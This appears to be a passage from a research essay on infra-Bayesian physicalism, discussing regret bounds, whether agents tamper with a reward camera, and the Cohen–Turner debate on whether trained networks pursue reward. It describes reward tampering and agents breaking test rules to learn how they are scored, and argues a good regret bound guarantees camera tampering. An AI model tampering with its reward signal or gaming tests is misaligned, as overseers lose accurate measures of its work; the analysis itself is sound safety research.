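Even a learner that met this guarantee would only find the plan that is best according to its prior over universes. The controller can still respond to evidence, such as the reward that follows when paper covers the camera. But the guarantee takes the prior as given, so it would not protect the agent from a prior that strongly favoured the wrong model of reward.

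Researchers have proved regret bounds for simpler infra-Bayesian agents. Appel and Kosoy (2025), in *Regret Bounds for Robust Online Decision Making*, consider an agent that repeatedly chooses an action, sees an observation and calculates its reward from the two. Each hypothesis gives every action a set of probability distributions, and nature can pick a different member each time, even in response to what the agent has done before. A household robot, for instance, could use fixed probabilities for its own movements and sets of probabilities for the people around it. Over T rounds, the regret is

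R = T · V* − expected total reward

where V* is the highest average reward per round that an agent could guarantee if it knew the true hypothesis. For tasks that consist of repeated episodes with a limited number of states, Appel and Kosoy prove a bound that grows roughly as √T. The previous bound grew as T^(2/3). For a million episodes, these are 1,000 and 10,000, ignoring the other factors in the bounds.

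Their algorithm is too slow to be practical. Kosoy and Pathak (2026), in *On the Computational Tractability of Robust Bandits*, found a fast one for a special case in which each hypothesis is a set of linear equations relating the action to the average outcome. The faster algorithm's regret also grows roughly as √T. They prove that several small generalizations of this case are NP-hard, so an efficient algorithm for them probably does not exist. If some outcomes that the true hypothesis allows never occur, the learner may never find out that they are possible, but this does not increase its regret.

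Both results assume a fixed boundary between the agent and its environment, and an agent that knows how to calculate its reward from its action and observation. If the reward is the number in the camera image, the proximal model is already the answer to Cohen's question about the reward's source.

The agent may still have to learn that covering the camera works. Suppose an uncovered camera brings an average reward of 0.9, a covered one brings 1, and one of the agent's hypotheses describes this correctly. Each round with the camera uncovered then adds 0.1 to the regret. If the regret over a million rounds is at most 1,000, the agent can leave the camera uncovered for at most 10,000 rounds on average, so it must cover the camera at least 99% of the time. The bound holds for every hypothesis in the agent's class, including any its designers found implausible. For an agent of this kind, a good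 regret bound therefore guarantees that it will tamper with its camera if it can. A bound for an agent that values the number on the box would have to measure a loss that the agent cannot always observe.

### Could a Cartesian agent discover physicalism?

Solomonoff's prior gives some weight to every computable hypothesis, so a Cartesian agent might find physicalism among its hypotheses and need no redesign. A selfish physicalist agent's beliefs can be written as an unusual prior over its own observations. But this prior has to contain G, because it predicts the observations by finding the histories on which the universe runs G. The prior also has to contain the agent's loss function if the universe may run several copies with different experiences.

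This rules physicalism out for AIXI. No computer can run AIXI, so it has no source code of finite length. A hypothesis that had to contain its code would be infinitely long, and AIXI would give it no weight.

Computable agents have finite source code, but Kosoy and Appel argue that the code of a highly intelligent one must be long. They measure intelligence by how rarely a randomly chosen policy does as well as the agent:

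g = −log₂ Pr(a random policy has a loss no higher than the agent's)

If the random policies come from a simplicity prior, the agent's own policy has a probability of at least about 2^−K(G), where K(G) is the length of its source code. The agent's intelligence g therefore cannot be much greater than K(G). If only one policy in 2^10,000 does as well as the agent, G is at least about 10,000 bits long, and so is any hypothesis that contains it. A very intelligent Cartesian agent would need a great deal of data before it took physicalism seriously.

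Kosoy told Filan that an agent with access to a computer might get around this, because the computer may be able to run a short version of the agent's program. Her toy example is AIXI with a computer that has a halting oracle, a device that can tell whether any given program will ever stop. A short program on this computer can implement AIXI, so a hypothesis about where the universe runs AIXI also becomes short. The agent might then start to reason as a physicalist even though nobody designed it to.

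Whether it did would depend on what else the physicalist hypothesis had to contain. Suppose the instructions for the bridge transform take 500 bits and the computer's short version of G takes 10. The physicalist hypothesis is then 1,490 bits shorter than a Cartesian one with the same physics and a 2,000-bit bridge rule, but 210 bits longer if the bridge rule takes only 300. The proximal model's lead would also be smaller than for an agent that was physicalist from the start. With a short version of G, the case is similar to the one where the prior measures length relative to the agent's own code, and there the lead was 130 or 20 bits.

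Kosoy said she was still a little confused about this possibility. She added that even if some Cartesian agents become physicalists on their own, researchers need the theory to predict what those agents will end up believing.

### Is there a fact about which programs run?

A physicalist agent that wants high rewards wants the universe to run G on certain histories. This goal is clear only if there is a fact about which programs the universe runs. But different agents may be certain of different outputs, as in the stone example. Kosoy and Appel replied that an agent's memory is part of the universe, so a program is running once any agent has learned its output.

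Under this reply, a program can very easily count as having been run. This has an odd consequence for reward seeking that Kosoy and Appel do not discuss. Suppose G contains the rule "if every reward so far has been the highest possible, lift the left hand". Someone reads the rule and writes down what G does on a complete history of blank images and perfect rewards. The note would be different if G returned something else, so it settles G's output at every step of that history. Under the selfish loss, the agent then counts as having lived that life, although no machine ever ran G step by step. An agent that wanted to simulate a perfect life for itself could write a line of text instead.

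The note meets the criterion, though one could object that it is not a computation, because the criterion requires only that the world depend on the output. By the same criterion, 63 objects in a 7-by-9 grid count as a calculation of 7×9. The note contains nothing that resembles an experience, so the example suggests that the criterion is too broad, at least for agents that value their own experiences.

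If physicalist agents agreed about which programs run, this would help people question an AI. Kosoy connected this to "eliciting latent knowledge", the problem of getting an AI to tell people honestly what it knows. A Cartesian AI's beliefs are about its own inputs. When it reports that the box displays 0.9, it may mean only that its camera will record 0.9, and its users could not tell from the answer which it meant. A physicalist AI and its users could both talk about programs and their outputs. They would still need to agree about which programs are running, and nobody has proved that they would.

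### From formal agents to trained ones

Training a neural network starts with random weights and adjusts them to improve the network's performance. The network never receives its own code or an instruction to weigh theories of physics by their length.

Kosoy does not think the missing source code prevents the theory from applying. If the theory is advice about how to reason, the recommended procedure can include a way to obtain its own source code. If the theory describes existing agents, only the person analysing an agent needs to know its code. That person could measure how well a network minimizes a physicalist loss even if the network had no access to its own weights.

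In such an analysis, G is the whole network. A billion weights of 16 bits each take up 16 billion bits. A shorter description might consist of the training program, its data and the random numbers it used, but most of that would record accidents, such as what people happened to write on the internet. In the earlier example, the proximal lead fell from 10,120 bits to 120 if all of G's bits were accidental. A trained network would probably be nearer the accidental end of that range, unless the universe is large enough for every version of the accidents to occur.

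*Non-Monotonic Infra-Bayesian Physicalism* speculates that AI systems that act as agents may eventually behave much like physicalist agents. The argument is that the theory solves several problems besides the one that motivated it, which would be surprising if it did not capture something important about agency. This is some evidence that the theory is natural, but the argument doesn't include a mechanism by which training would push a network towards physicalist behaviour.

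In a more relevant result, Nayebi (*What Capable Agents Must Know*, 2026) proves that an agent with low average regret must have a model of its world and a memory that works like a set of beliefs. A capable network may therefore be able to represent both the box and the camera, as Cohen's argument requires. The theorem does not determine which of the two the network will pursue.

The dispute between Cohen and Alex Turner about whether trained agents pursue reward at all turns on how training uses the reward. In the simplest policy-gradient method, a standard form of reinforcement learning, each action changes the weights by

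η · R · ∇ log π(a | h)

Here R is the reward, η sets the step size, and the last factor is the direction of weight change that makes action a more likely after history h. The reward determines how strongly training reinforces the action. The network need not receive the reward as an input or contain any representation of it.

This supports Turner's claim that reward shapes a network without necessarily becoming its goal. A network that has never covered its camera has never had that action reinforced. If it covers the camera by accident during training and the reward rises, the formula makes it more likely to do so again, whatever its goal. Cohen's reply about unfamiliar games applies to networks that must work out what brings reward in each new task, since they could also work out that controlling the signal brings reward.

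As long as the box and the signal agree, a network that pursues the box and one that pursues the signal take the same actions and receive the same rewards. The kind of network that training produces then depends on inductive bias, which comes from things like the network's architecture, starting weights and earlier training. This bias plays the role that the prior over goals played in the formal comparison. But nobody has shown that it halves a goal's weight for each extra bit of description, or which language the description would be written in.

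We could not identify trained agents' goal just by observing that they pay close attention to how people score them. Suppose some agents taking a test broke its rules to find out how it was scored, but did not try to steal the answers.

Agents with reward-based goals would need some idea of a scoring process. But an agent that only wants to do a task well can also benefit from knowing how testers will judge it, just as a student who loves history may want to see the marking scheme. Telling the two goals apart would require seeing what the agents do when they know that the score conflicts with the intended task.

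Even then, their behavior would not reveal a prior. A network might choose the score because goals about scores are short, because its training data included many accounts of people gaming tests, or because earlier training rewarded it for doing so. A more direct experiment would train many networks on tasks in which the signal and the world agree, varying the length of the rule that defines the signal, and then test them on tasks in which the signal and the world disagree. If each extra bit halved the odds that a network follows the signal rather than the world, training would resemble a simplicity prior over goals. The experiment would still not test the physicalist prior over universes, because the networks would not have to find their own source code in a theory of physics.
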